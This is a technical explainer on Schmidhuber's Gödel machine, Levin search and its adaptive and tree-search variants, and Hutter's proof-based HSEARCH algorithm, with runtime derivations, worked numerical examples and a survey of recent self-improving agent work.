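# Gödel machines and Levin search: self-improving programs that change themselves only on proof

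## What these systems do and the ideas they rest on

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving computer program. The program changes its own code only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, its surroundings and its goal, that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing with the current code. With such a proof, it may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

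Trying a change to see whether it helps, the obvious alternative to proof, can fail outright for a program with a single life. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that measuring how much reward a new behaviour earns over a whole life would use up that life, leaving no time to profit from the result. A proof can show beforehand that a change is worth making. Checking a proof takes little time, but finding one may take very long, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that.

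Schmidhuber's first proof searcher for the Gödel machine is a form of Levin search, or universal search, a much older method. Levin search runs all programs side by side, giving each a fixed share of the computing time, until one produces a solution that passes a check.

### Chronology

Leonid Levin published universal search in 1973 and returned to it in 1984. In 2001 Marcus Hutter, then a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, presented an algorithm that searches through proofs for programs that are provably correct and provably fast. The journal version, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, came out in June 2002. The first version of Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS), which extends Levin search from one task to a sequence of tasks, followed in July 2002. The first version of the Gödel machine paper is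 dated 25 September 2003, and the fifth is dated December 2006. Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) places OOPS and the Gödel machine in a line of his work that starts with his diploma thesis.

Since 2024 several groups have used the name "Gödel machine" for agents built on large language models that test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let a language model rewrite the agent's running code in response to its scores on tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and they run each new version on coding benchmarks. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), the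 evaluators that score the agents improve along with them. Schmidhuber co-authored the 2025 work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists alongside the newer Mendel Gödel Machine. By August 2026 there were enough of these systems for the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) to give them their own heading.

### Programs as strings of bits

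A universal computer can run any program it receives as part of its input. Alan Turing described such machines in 1936. A laptop is one, apart from its limited memory, which is why it can emulate a games console from the 1980s. The output of a universal computer U running program p on input x is usually written U(p, x). For example, if p squares numbers, then U(p, 7) = 49. Every program is a finite string of zeros and ones, so a machine can list them all, shortest first, which gives the idea of searching "all programs" a clear meaning.

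A search that runs every program must divide its running time among them. A common choice is to give a program p of length l(p) bits the weight 2^(−l(p)), so that each extra bit halves its share. If every bit string counts as a program, these weights cannot be used as fractions of the total running time, because their sum is infinite. The two one-bit strings have weight 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings have weight 1/4 each, and so on, so the strings of each length add 1 to the sum.

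Self-delimiting programs remove the problem. A program is self-delimiting if the computer can tell from the program's own bits where it ends, so no program is the beginning of another. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

The weights of self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1, which is called the Kraft inequality. If we toss a fair coin forever, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the chance that the sequence begins with the program p is p's weight, 2^(−l(p)), because each of its l(p) bits has to match. The sequence cannot begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which cannot happen with self-delimiting programs. The weights are therefore the chances of mutually exclusive events, so they cannot add up to more than 1.

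OOPS ensures this property by writing programs while it runs them. The computer executes the instructions it has so far and adds a new one only when execution needs it. On a given task, the computer adds nothing to a program that has halted, so that program cannot be the beginning of a longer one.

Such a distribution over programs is the searcher's prior, or bias, and it determines how much search time each program gets. It can depend on more than program length. Schmidhuber lets the instructions written so far change the probabilities for the next one, so a long program made of likely instructions can have a high weight.

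### Running times and what O() leaves out

The theorems about these searchers mostly use O() notation. A running time is O(f(k)) if, for all inputs above some size, it is at most c · f(k), where k is the input size and c is a fixed constant. A program that takes 3k² + 1000 steps therefore runs in O(k²) time. The notation drops both the constant factor 3 and the additive constant 1000.

Big-O notation ignores constant factors, which is convenient for comparing how methods scale but doesn't show how long a program will take. For example, a program that needs k² steps on an input of size k is faster than one that needs 2^500 · k steps whenever k is less than 2^500, a number with 151 digits. Nobody will ever have a larger input, yet the second program has the better bound, O(k) rather than O(k²).

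Hutter and Schmidhuber, who developed algorithms of this kind, both acknowledge that big-O notation can hide very large constant factors. Hutter avoids the notation where he can because it would count 10^42 as O(1). Schmidhuber remarks that the last runner to finish an Olympic 100 m final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, and that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe.

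### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system has a language of symbol strings, a set of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and inference rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Every statement in a proof is a theorem.

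Such a system can describe a computer as well as numbers. For example, Schmidhuber gives an axiom about a processor's instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Ignoring overflow, if the pointer holds n at time t and a certain bit is 0, meaning no jump, then the pointer holds n + 1 at time t + 1. If we also know that the pointer holds 7 at time 100 and that the bit is 0, we can infer by modus ponens that the pointer holds 8 at time 101. A proof about what a program will do later is a very long chain of such steps, shortened where general theorems allow.

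Checking a proof is much faster than finding one. Similarly, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 is faster than finding the two factors of 8051. Hutter calculates how long it takes to check a proof. The checker goes through the statements one at a time, testing whether each is an axiom or follows by modus ponens from a pair of earlier statements. Each test takes time proportional to the length l of the whole proof, and the number of statements is at most proportional to l, so the check needs on the order of l² steps.

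Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. There are nearly 2^(l+1) bit strings of length up to l, and a search with nothing to guide it has to try them in turn. Checking a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much text as a sentence of 125 characters, takes roughly a million steps (times a constant), but the number of candidates up to that length has 302 digits.

Trying strings in order of length works in principle, because the search eventually reaches a proof of any statement that has one. If a statement has no proof, the search runs forever, and not having found one yet does not show that none exists, however long the search has run.

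Two properties of formal systems are easy to run together. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, that is, never both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose the axioms for a robot give its tank a capacity of 20 litres and the real tank holds 10. No contradiction need follow from the mistake. The system may still prove that the robot can reach a depot where it will in fact never arrive. (What a system can prove about its own soundness is a further matter, and Löb's theorem sets narrow limits to it.)

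### Expected utility

A Gödel machine must prove that making a rewrite has a higher expected utility than not making it. A utility function assigns a number to how well things go. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. For example, if a rewrite takes time that would have earned 10 units of reward and has a 30% chance of bringing in 50 units later, its expected gain is 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5. The rewrite is worth making, even though it has a 70% chance of being a waste.

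In Schmidhuber's typical case the machine receives a reward r(t) at each time step t and lives until time T. Its utility in state s, with its environment in state Env, is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here "time" is the present step, and E_μ is the expectation under μ, the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine need not be given μ. It may be given only a set M of possible distributions that includes μ, in which case M expresses its designers' assumptions about the world. It need not be given T either, and actions that prolong its life are favoured if they raise the expected sum. The utility also accounts for the resources used in computing, including the search for proofs, so a slow search lowers it. Other measures can replace this one, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as they can be written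 formally.

### Three theorems about limits

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 states that any formal system that covers elementary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, is either inconsistent or leaves some true statement of arithmetic without a proof. Gödel showed this by constructing a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". Schmidhuber's essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2006) dates the beginnings of artificial intelligence to Gödel's 1931 paper, which is part of the reason for the Gödel machine's name.

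Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as returning 0 on every input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide whether any given program has it, though individual cases may still be easy.

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable speed-up chosen in advance, some problem exists for which every program that solves it can be beaten by that much, on all but finitely many inputs, by another program. Hutter notes that the faster programs grow in size. No algorithm can produce the whole sequence of these programs.

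### How a program can contain its own description

To prove anything about a change to its own code, a program needs a description of itself. That description can't simply be a full copy of the program's text placed inside that text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

The way out is to store only part of the text and to use that part twice. Here is an instruction in English that does it:

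Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out this instruction writes down the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The quoted part is a template that does not contain a copy of the whole instruction. Writing the template once as plain text and once in quotation marks produces the whole.

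A program can do the same. These two lines of the programming language Python print exactly themselves:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line fills the template with its own text. Python replaces %r with the text of s in quotation marks, \n with a line break and %% with a single % sign, and the result is the two lines above.

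A longer program can rebuild its full text in the same way and, instead of printing it, keep it in memory to count its characters, look for mistakes, or use it in proofs. Schmidhuber needs this last use, and he answers the worry about circularity by observing that some software may include a program that can print the software. The machine's axioms about its own starting state state the values of its bits, for example that bits 7 to 9 at time 1 were 010. The machine can generate each axiom when it needs one for a proof, so it doesn't have to store a separate list of them.

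## Levin search: running every program at once

Levin search solves problems whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is inverting a function. Given a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly and a value x, the task is to find an input y such that g(y) = x. Factoring is one such problem. If g multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and x is 8051, then y is the pair 83 and 97. Finding a proof of a given statement is another such problem, since proofs are quick to check.

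According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017), Levin published the method in the same 1973 paper in which he defined the class NP, independently of Stephen Cook. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows whether all these problems also have programs that find solutions in polynomial time. If they do, Levin search also finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, because the fast programs are among those it runs.

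### The phases

The search goes through phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Phase i has a budget of 2^i steps, which the search divides as follows:

1. Each program p gets a limit of 2^i · P(p) steps, where P(p) is its prior probability.
2. The search runs each program on the problem up to its limit and checks any output. Checking counts towards the limit.
3. If an output passes the check, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the next phase begins, with twice the budget.

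Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In phase 3 the budget is 8 steps, and the programs get 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them. In phase 4 they get 8, 4, 2 and 2. With infinitely many programs, most have a limit below one step in any given phase and do not run. The limit also stops any program caught in an infinite loop, so every phase ends.

Every phase restarts its programs from the beginning. The repeated work is limited because the budget doubles with each phase, so all the earlier phases together use less than the last phase's budget.

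### How long the search takes

The weights sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. Suppose that some program p solves the problem in t steps, checking included. It finishes in the first phase for which 2^i · P(p) ≥ t. One phase earlier the limit was still too small, so 2^(i−1) · P(p) < t, and therefore 2^i < 2t/P(p). The phases up to and including this one take

2 + 4 + … + 2^i < 2 · 2^i < 4t / P(p)

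steps in total. If another program succeeds sooner, so much the better. Chedid gives a similar derivation, which he credits to Ray Solomonoff, with a factor of 2 instead of 4. That version holds when the program uses up its whole limit in the final phase.

The prior of p does not depend on the size of the problem. If p takes f(k) steps on inputs of size k, Levin search therefore takes O(f(k)) steps, the same order as the best program for the job, with 4/P(p) as the constant factor. (The OOPS paper prints the bound as O(P(p)f(k)). This must be a slip, since P(p) is less than 1 and the search would then finish sooner than the program it is looking for. The correct form is f(k)/P(p).)

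For example, suppose a 20-bit program, with prior 2^(−20), needs 1,000 steps. In phase 29 its limit is 2^9 = 512 steps, which is too few. In phase 30 it gets 1,024 and finishes. The whole search takes fewer than 2^31 steps (about 2 billion), or roughly two seconds at a billion steps a second.

A 40-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 50, and the whole search takes up to 26 days. A 100-bit program, which is less than 13 characters of text, finishes in phase 110. If the other programs use their full shares, the search has already run about 10^33 steps before that phase begins. At a billion steps a second, that takes about 4 × 10^16 years, or about three million times the age of the universe.

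The phase numbers in these examples come from adding the program's length, l(p), to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, t. For the 20-bit program, 20 + log₂ 1,000 is just under 30. A string's Levin complexity is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t among all programs that output it, and Levin search tests candidate solutions roughly in order of increasing Levin complexity. A program ten bits longer than another therefore finishes earlier in the search only if it runs more than about 1,000 times faster.

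### SIMPLE and SEARCH

The phases are one way to divide time among the programs. Hutter compares two schedules from a textbook by Li and Vitányi, who call them SIMPLE and SEARCH. SEARCH is essentially the phased algorithm. SIMPLE lists all programs and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. The order of execution begins 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5.

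If the k-th program on the list solves the problem in t steps, SIMPLE solves it in at most 2^k · t + 2^(k−1) steps. The factor 2^k can be huge even for a short program, because k is the program's position in the list, not its length in bits. In a list of all bit strings, shortest first, the 20-bit strings start after the millionth place. SIMPLE would give such a program less than one step in 2^1,000,000, whereas SEARCH gives it one step in 2^20 (about a million).

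Li and Vitányi suggest that SIMPLE therefore scales worse with k. Hutter disagrees, because SEARCH is itself a program and so appears at some position s on SIMPLE's list. SIMPLE runs SEARCH at every 2^s-th step, so it is slower than SEARCH by at most a factor of about 2^s, which doesn't depend on the problem or on k. The two schedules are equally good in O() notation, but Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice because 2^s is rather large.

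### Bias-optimality

The bound 4t/P(p) depends on the prior, so a definition of "optimal" for Levin search must mention the prior. Schmidhuber supplied one, summarized in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) as the rule that no program gets more running time than its probability times the total search time.

The formal definition, in the OOPS paper, covers a class of problems r and candidate solutions p, where t(p, r) is the time needed to create and test p on r. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T, it solves every problem r in the class that has a solution p with

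t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) · T / n.

A searcher is bias-optimal if n = 1. By the calculation above, the phased version of Levin search satisfies the condition with n = 4. For example, suppose the total time is one hour and the prior of some program is one in a thousand. A bias-optimal searcher is certain to succeed if the program needs at most 3.6 seconds, whereas Levin search is guaranteed to succeed only if it needs at most 0.9 seconds.

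A bias-optimal searcher can still need longer than the age of the universe if its prior gives the useful programs tiny probabilities. The guarantee is useful when there are few candidates and the prior is sensible. Schmidhuber's example is a choice between depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which explores all paths one step at a time. Breadth-first search is often preferable but needs more storage, and moving data from memory to disk can slow it down by a factor of 10,000 or more. Giving each method half the time takes at most about twice as long as running only the faster one.

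### Where the method fails

Levin search is of little use when outputs can't be checked quickly. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. The check he has in mind takes about c · n^2.81 steps, roughly as many as the fastest multiplication method he cites, and Levin search has to repeat it for many wrong outputs. (Faster checks exist if a small chance of error is acceptable.) Hutter's own algorithm avoids the repeated checks by looking for a proof that a program is correct on all inputs.

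Levin search can also fail to answer yes-or-no questions. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Levin search will find such a choice if one exists, since a computer can check it quickly. Otherwise, no output passes the check and the search runs forever. Nobody knows a quick way to check the answer "no" for every formula.

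Lifelong reward is the hardest case, because fully testing one behaviour takes the whole life. Even short trials use up part of the learner's limited time, as does learning a policy in the first place, as Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) note in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. A Gödel machine therefore applies Levin search to proofs about behaviours, because it can check a proof without trying out the behaviour.

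### Adaptive Levin search

If the learner can go back to the start after each attempt, the check again takes little computation. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, used such restarts to solve mazes in which the agent cannot tell exactly where it is. The 1997 paper describes one such maze, a grid of 39 × 38 fields with 952 free. The agent can detect only whether the way ahead is blocked and whether the fields to its left and right are free. Its programs are built from nine instructions. Eight move the agent forward until some condition holds, then either turn it or leave its direction unchanged. The ninth is a jump that allows loops. This is a restricted form of Levin search, because the nine instructions do not make up a universal programming language.

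The search found a four-instruction program that follows a shortest path of 127 steps. The program goes forward until it passes the fifth opening on the left, turns left, and does this six times. Finding it took 97,395,311 steps. Dividing 127 by the program's prior probability, about 2.65 × 10^(−7), gives a rough estimate of 480 million steps. The search took about a fifth of that, probably because programs stopped as soon as they hit a wall and many used only a little of their allotted time.

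Schmidhuber and colleagues compared this with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. Random search and two versions of Q-learning with limited information about their position failed to solve the maze within a billion steps. A third version, which could tell all 952 fields apart, needed 694,933 steps on average, about 140 times fewer than Levin search. The result therefore supports searching through programs when the agent sees little and a short program with loops is enough. However, the instructions suited the maze well, and only Levin search had the jump instruction.

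Unlike plain Levin search, adaptive Levin search learns from success by raising the probabilities of the instructions in a successful program before it starts the next problem. An instruction with probability P rises to P + γ(1 − P), where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and an alternative at the same place in the program with probability Q falls to (1 − γ)Q. With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.32, the successful one rises from 11% to about 40%, and each of the others falls to under 8%.

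In a smaller maze with seven goals, each farther away than the last, plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find them all. The adaptive version needed 650,000 with the best of the 95 learning rates the experimenters tried.

The adjustments can also slow the search. At γ = 0.32, the probability of a four-instruction program that differs from the successful one at every position falls to 0.68^4, or about 21%, of its earlier value, so the search takes roughly five times as long to reach it. On the four easiest goals, adaptive search took 12,900 steps, compared with 8,700 for plain search. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore added a procedure that undoes changes to the prior if the rate of reward has not improved since. This cut the 650,000 steps to 405,000 and made the method much less sensitive to the learning rate. There was still no proof that the remaining changes would help with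 the next task, a problem Schmidhuber later tried to solve with OOPS.

### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) applies Levin's idea to sequences of actions instead of programs. The method is for single-player puzzles without chance, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The possible sequences of moves form a tree, with one node for each sequence. A policy, which a neural network can learn, gives a probability to every move in every position. The probability π(n) of a node n is the product of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it.

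Levin tree search always expands the node n with the lowest d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is the number of moves taken to reach the node and π(n) is its probability. Expanding a node means generating the positions one move further on. The formula is Levin search's ratio of time to probability, with the number of moves in place of running time. A search that used probability alone could get stuck on an endless branch with only one possible move at each step. Every node on that branch would have the same probability, say 1/2, so the search would never try a solution of probability 1/4 elsewhere.

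The search reaches a solution n after at most d(n)/π(n) expansions. To see why, call this ratio c. Every node expanded by then has a ratio of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The path to each leaf of the expanded tree contains no more nodes than the leaf's depth, and the probabilities of the leaves sum to at most 1, so the tree has at most c nodes.

If a policy gives each correct move in a 30-move solution a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.042, and the bound is about 700 expansions. If the policy instead chooses evenly among four moves, the bound is about 3 × 10^19. A sequence of moves cannot contain loops as a program can, so a long solution is likely only if the policy gives its moves high probabilities.

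In the 2018 experiments, the network on its own solved around 65% of levels during training when it played through them once. With Levin tree search, it solved all 1,000 Sokoban test levels. LAMA, an established planning program, also solved them all, with fewer expansions in total (3.2 million against 6.6 million). Levin tree search used most of its expansions on two levels, and on the other 998 it needed fewer than LAMA (2.7 million against 3.1 million). Replacing 1% of the policy with random choice reduced Levin tree search's total to 5.0 million, since no move then had a probability close to zero.

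The bound can also be used as a training objective. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, add up d(n)/π(n) over the solutions found so far and adjust the policy to reduce the sum. Instead of a neural network, they use many small probability tables, each covering one fragment of the puzzle, and multiply their predictions. This makes the sum a convex function of the parameters, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The resulting policy solved every test instance of the 24-tile sliding puzzle, whereas an earlier neural network had solved under 1%. On Rubik's cube it needed 498 expansions on average. DeepCubeA, a neural-network solver designed to find short solutions, needs around 600,000, but its solutions are shorter, averaging 21.5 moves against 81.7.

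A language model can also supply the policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to partial lines of reasoning, with a probability for each possible next thought. The bound on expansions still applies because it holds for any tree.

Long solutions still take many steps to find, because their probabilities shrink with every move. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, address this by starting a new search at every node and dividing the time among the searches according to weights. Their example is a binary tree of depth 100 with one solution at the bottom and 1,000 marked nodes halfway down, one of them on the path to the solution. Ordinary Levin tree search may need 2^99 expansions, about 6 × 10^29. Finding all the marked nodes first and then searching below each takes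 about 2 × 10^18. In the best case, with q well-placed starting points, their algorithm reduces a search of T steps to the order of q · T^(1/q). With three such points, a trillion steps would become about 30,000, times a constant. The gain depends on weights that favour the right nodes, and the paper leaves open how to find such weights.

Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) compute the weights automatically in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*. One method groups similar regions of the puzzle into clusters and favours nodes in small clusters. Another favours nodes that a learned estimate places close to the goal, and a hybrid adds the two. They compare the hybrid with weighted A*, which relies on the distance estimate alone, and with the method from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), in which a network proposes intermediate goals.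 The table gives the average number of expansions on test problems.

| Puzzle | Levin tree search | Weighted A* | Subgoal method with distance estimate | Hybrid rerooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 195,451 | 481 | 360 | 93 |
| CraftWorld | 306,224 | 1,888 | 1,413 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,201 | 1,631 | 1,736 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 180,381 | 46 | 56 |

All the methods solved every test problem, except that plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash levels. The largest gaps between methods are partly due to training. Tuero and colleagues remark that methods that did not finish training did much worse because their networks had learned little. On Sokoban, where all the methods did reasonably well, rerooting improved only slightly on plain Levin tree search, and weighted A* was better than both.

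Rerooting had a clearer advantage when Tuero and colleagues made BoulderDash harder by filling more of each level with irrelevant dirt. At 30% dirt, the subgoal method solved 11 of 10,000 training levels before it ran out of time. At 50%, the hybrid still solved 9,990, while rerooting by clusters alone solved 605.

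## Hutter's search for provably fast programs

Levin search gives the successful program only a small fraction of its time, and it must check the output of every program that halts. Hutter's algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, avoids both problems by searching through proofs. It starts from a program p\* that computes the desired function, or from a formal specification of it. It looks for proofs that another program p gives the same output as p\* on every input and finishes within a certain time. Once it has such a proof, it can run p without checking the result.

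The time bound, written t_p, is a small program that takes the input x and outputs a number of steps. For example, the schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n²(2n − 1) steps, so 2n³ is a valid bound. Computing 2n³ is much faster than multiplying the matrices, so HSEARCH can compare programs by their bounds before running them.

### The three processes

HSEARCH runs three processes at the same time:

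1. Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, shortest first. Whenever the last line of a proof states that p agrees with p\* on every input and that t_p bounds p's running time on every input, A adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
2. Process B gets another 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the present input x. Like Levin search, it runs these computations side by side, giving each pair a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)), so a slow one cannot hold up the rest. If a bound turns out lower than the best so far, its program becomes the current program.
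3. Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current program on x for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting from the beginning each time. Before each period it switches to a better program if B has found one. When a program halts within its period, C outputs the result and HSEARCH stops.

The current program is p\* itself until B has computed a first bound, so C does useful work from the start if p\* is a program.

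### The theorem and its constants

Let p be any program with a proof of the required kind. Hutter shows that HSEARCH finishes on input x within

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p

steps, where time_tp(x) is the time needed to compute the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p, its time bound or the proof in advance.

To derive the bound, first consider how long A needs to reach the proof. If the proof has l(proof) bits, A examines fewer than 2^(l(proof)+1) candidates before finding it, and checking each takes on the order of l(proof)² steps. Since A gets a tenth of the time, it needs at most

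T_A = 10 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²).

B then has to compute t_p(x), with a tenth of the time and a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) within that. It finishes by

T_B = T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x).

From then on, the current program has a bound of at most t_p(x), but C still has to reach a period long enough for that program to finish. If that period comes right after the one under way at T_B, C finishes by 4 · T_B. Otherwise, C keeps doubling the period until it exceeds the bound. That last period is at most twice the bound, and all the periods together take at most four times the bound. Since C gets only 80% of the time, the total time is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times the bound.

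For example, suppose that a program takes 1,024 steps and its bound is exact. The period of 1,024 steps is one step too short, because C requires the program to halt in fewer steps than the period allows. The program finishes halfway through the next period, which has 2,048 steps. By then C has taken 2,047 + 1,024 = 3,071 steps, and HSEARCH as a whole has taken about 3,839, or 3.75 times 1,024. Hutter's factor of 5 is higher because his derivation counts the last period in full.

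In either case the total is at most 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(x). Multiplying out 4 · T_B gives the two constants:

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is 40 · 2^1001 · 1,000², or about 10^309 steps, ignoring the factor hidden in the O(). At a billion steps a second, that would take about 3 × 10^292 years. The other constant, d_p, is smaller because the last line of the proof contains both p and t_p, so the proof must be longer than the two together. If p and t_p have 100 bits between them, d_p is still about 5 × 10^31.

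These figures assume that the computer can switch between processes without losing time. Hutter notes that running them in turn need not slow A and B by more than a factor of 4, or slow C at all.

A's work does not depend on x. If HSEARCH computes the same function for many inputs, A can continue from where it stopped, so the time c_p is spent only once.

Hutter suggests two ways to reduce the constants. The first is to replace the blind listing of proofs with a good theorem prover, perhaps for a restricted class of problems. The second, which he calls more speculative, is to write proofs in a "holographic" form that can be checked much faster. He expects this to reduce the constants to their logarithms. But faster checking alone could not do that, because most of c_p's size comes from the number of candidate proofs.

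### Multiplying matrices

Hutter's main example is matrix multiplication, for which Levin search is of little use. Let p\* be the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes at most c · n^2.81 steps for some constant c. By the theorem, even if the designer does not know about Strassen's method, HSEARCH needs at most 5c · n^2.81 steps, plus a term for computing the bound, which grows only like (log n)^2, plus the constant c_p.

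There may be an undiscovered method of multiplying n × n matrices that takes only d · n² log n steps for some constant d. If it exists and its correctness and time bound can be proved, HSEARCH already runs in 5d · n² log n steps plus lower-order terms. If Strassen's method were the best one, using HSEARCH would be pointless, since anyone could run Strassen's method directly.

For any matrix of practical size, the additive constant outweighs these savings. If the proof about the faster method has 1,000 bits, the guarantee is better than the schoolbook method's 2n³ steps only when n is above roughly 10^103. For smaller matrices that people actually use, C would finish running the schoolbook program long before A reached the proof, so the user would get the schoolbook method, slowed down by a factor of up to five.

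### Which programs the theorem covers

The factor of 5 is only meaningful if t_p is close to p's real running time and quick to compute. Many standard algorithms have such bounds, but nobody knows a good one for others, such as many programs for the travelling salesman problem. In those cases HSEARCH can use the running time itself as the bound, which B computes by running p and counting the steps. Then time_tp(x) is about as large as p's running time, so the slowdown factor becomes 5 + d_p, which is exponential in program length, as in Levin search. The theorem does not help with problems that lack a precise specification.

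Hutter's theorem is compatible with Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. Since HSEARCH is itself a program for such a problem, some program q must beat it by far more than a constant factor on all but finitely many inputs. But Hutter's theorem compares HSEARCH only with programs that have a correctness proof. If q had one, HSEARCH would be slower by at most the factor 5 + d_q, apart from the additive constant. The formal system therefore has no proof that q is correct, so HSEARCH does not use q.

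Hutter shows that provably correct programs need not grow in length, unlike the ever faster programs in Blum's theorem. Suppose HSEARCH is given the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p\*, instead of p\* itself. HSEARCH's own instructions add only a fixed number of bits, so the combined program is within a constant of the shortest length. It also satisfies the same kind of time bound as before. Longer programs can still save a finite number of steps, but they cannot improve how the running time grows.

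The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that HSEARCH itself lacks a correctness proof of the kind it requires of other programs. HSEARCH relies on whatever its formal system proves. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that an incorrect program is correct, so a proof that HSEARCH always gives the right output would also show that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter's argument that HSEARCH is correct therefore has to come from outside that system.

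### From 5 to 1 + ε

Giving C nearly all of the time reduces the factor of 5 to 4 + ε for any positive ε, but c_p and d_p then grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter reported in 2002 that he could not reduce the factor further.

Schmidhuber nevertheless gives the factor as 1 + ε. In the OOPS paper, he credits this to a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. In the Gödel machine paper, he cites Hutter's 2002 article for it, which proves only 4 + ε. Schmidhuber's 2006 essay on the history of AI repeats the figure without a derivation.

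A small change to C yields the lower factor. The factor of 4 comes from restarting programs, so the modified C runs the current program without interruption and tracks how many steps that program may still need, which is its time bound minus the steps already taken. C switches to a new program only if the new program's entire time bound is smaller than this remainder.

Once B has computed t_p(x), the remainder is at most t_p(x), since otherwise C would switch to p. After that, each step of C lowers the remainder by one, and any further switch lowers it more, so C finishes after at most t_p(x) more steps. If A and B each get 1% of the time, HSEARCH needs at most T_B + t_p(x)/0.98 in total, so the factor is about 1.02. The constants begin with 100 instead of 40 because A and B now run ten times more slowly, but T_B is no longer multiplied by 4.

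This improvement matters only for inputs so large that t_p(x) outweighs c_p. For a running time of a million steps and a 1,000-bit proof, the guaranteed upper bound is about 10^309 steps whether the factor is 5 or 1.02.

### A variation without the additive constant?

Fouad Chedid's 2017 paper proposes a simpler algorithm that searches proofs in phases, with a budget t that doubles each phase. In each phase, the algorithm examines proofs of up to log₂ t bits, evaluates the time bounds it finds, and then runs the program with the lowest bound for at most t steps. Chedid claims a total running time of O(l(f)²) · t_p(x), where l(f) is the length of the proof f that leads to the program. This would replace Hutter's factor of 5 with a larger one but remove the additive constant.

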